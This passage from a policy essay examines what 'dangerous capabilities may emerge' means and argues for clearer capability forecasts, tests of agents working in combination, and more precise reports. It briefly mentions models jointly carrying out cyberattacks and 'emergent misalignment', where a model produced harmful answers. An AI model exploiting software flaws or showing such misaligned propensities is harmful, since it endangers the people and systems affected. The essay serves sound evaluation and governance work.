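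Inspecting the network makes sense if the developer knows what mechanism to look for. Under Krakauer's definition, however, a model that used thousands of unrelated rules of thumb to break into computers might not have an emergent capability, because no simpler description would explain how it worked. Its attacks would be just as damaging, so a search for compact mechanisms can add to tests of behaviour but cannot replace them.

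Testing agents together matters because passing tests separately does not show that they are safe in combination. One agent might be good at finding flaws and another at writing the code to exploit them. Each could pass a test for complete attacks, even if the two together could carry one out. Ten kinds of agent can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a developer would have to concentrate on the combinations it plans to use.

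If "emerge" means only "appear", the warning also covers abilities that people discover after release. For these, Anderljung and colleagues recommend repeating a short version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, to account for new prompts and tools. They also want developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly. Definitions that compare models of different sizes do not lead to this advice, because a released model stays the same size.

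A cautious developer with enough money would do most of these things, but one with a limited budget has to choose, and the definition it has in mind may determine what it leaves out. Acting only on abilities that meet one definition would be especially unwise. If a developer's small and large models can both exploit a flaw, the skill is not emergent within that family under Wei's definition, even though both models are dangerous rather than only the large one.

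### The case for a loose word

The warning that "dangerous capabilities may emerge" is vague but still useful. Under every definition in the table, it is a good reason for developers to test widely and not to assume that the next model will be like the last one.

Anderljung and colleagues have a related reason to accept some vagueness. They propose regulating models that could have dangerous capabilities, not only those that do, because many precautions have to start before anyone can test the finished model. Waiting for proof that a particular ability would appear abruptly at a particular size would delay those precautions too long. A strict definition could also create loopholes. If a law applied only to abilities absent from smaller models, a company could avoid it by showing that a smaller model had succeeded a few times.

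These arguments justify a broad warning, but they don't show that "emergent" is the best word for it. "Models may have dangerous abilities that their developers do not know about" is equally broad and harder to misread or dismiss. People who took the warning about emergent abilities to be about sudden jumps could treat Schaeffer's paper as refuting it, as Stanford HAI's article did, although most of the reasons for concern had nothing to do with jumps.

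Emergence is also too loosely defined to be a good basis for legal duties. Anderljung and colleagues want a legal definition to be precise, understandable and practicable, and flexible enough to allow for technical progress, without covering too much or too little. They admit that their own definition of frontier AI is not yet precise enough for regulation. None of the definitions of emergence would meet all these requirements either. Bommasani's definition covers almost every ability of a language model, and Krakauer's requires evidence that regulators could rarely obtain.

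### Clearer warnings and reports

The simplest remedy is to state which sense of "emergence" is intended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does so in one sentence, which also rules out the two meanings a reader is most likely to add. Another remedy is to replace the word with the EU code's distinctions between capabilities, propensities and affordances. Three-digit addition in GPT-3 was a new capability. The harmful answers in emergent misalignment mainly reflected a new propensity, since the model could already write such sentences. A model that solves harder problems once it has a search engine has gained an affordance. Each requires a different response, such as further testing, retraining or restricted access to tools.

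CSET recommends more research on measuring and predicting capabilities, including their effects outside benchmarks. Until that research succeeds, a report of an unexpected ability would be easier to evaluate if it included a few facts that the arguments over emergence have shown to matter:

- the exact task, the metric and the number of attempts;
- which earlier models the testers tried, and whether they used the same prompts and tools;
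- what the developer knows about related training data;
- what anyone had predicted, and when they recorded the prediction.

A developer could replace "dangerous capabilities may emerge" with a specific forecast, such as this hypothetical one: "With 50 attempts at each, our current model exploited 3 of 200 known software flaws. Our next model will use four times as much computation, and we expect it to exploit between 10 and 40. We will test it four times during training and stop training if it exploits more than 40." Outsiders could later check whether the forecast was right and whether the developer kept its promise.

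Such a statement covers only the abilities that someone has thought to test. For the others, the developer would have to add a sentence such as "The model may also have dangerous abilities that we have not tested for." That is as vague as the original warning, but it gives the reason, and it does not suggest that the abilities will arrive suddenly or that a smoother metric would remove them.
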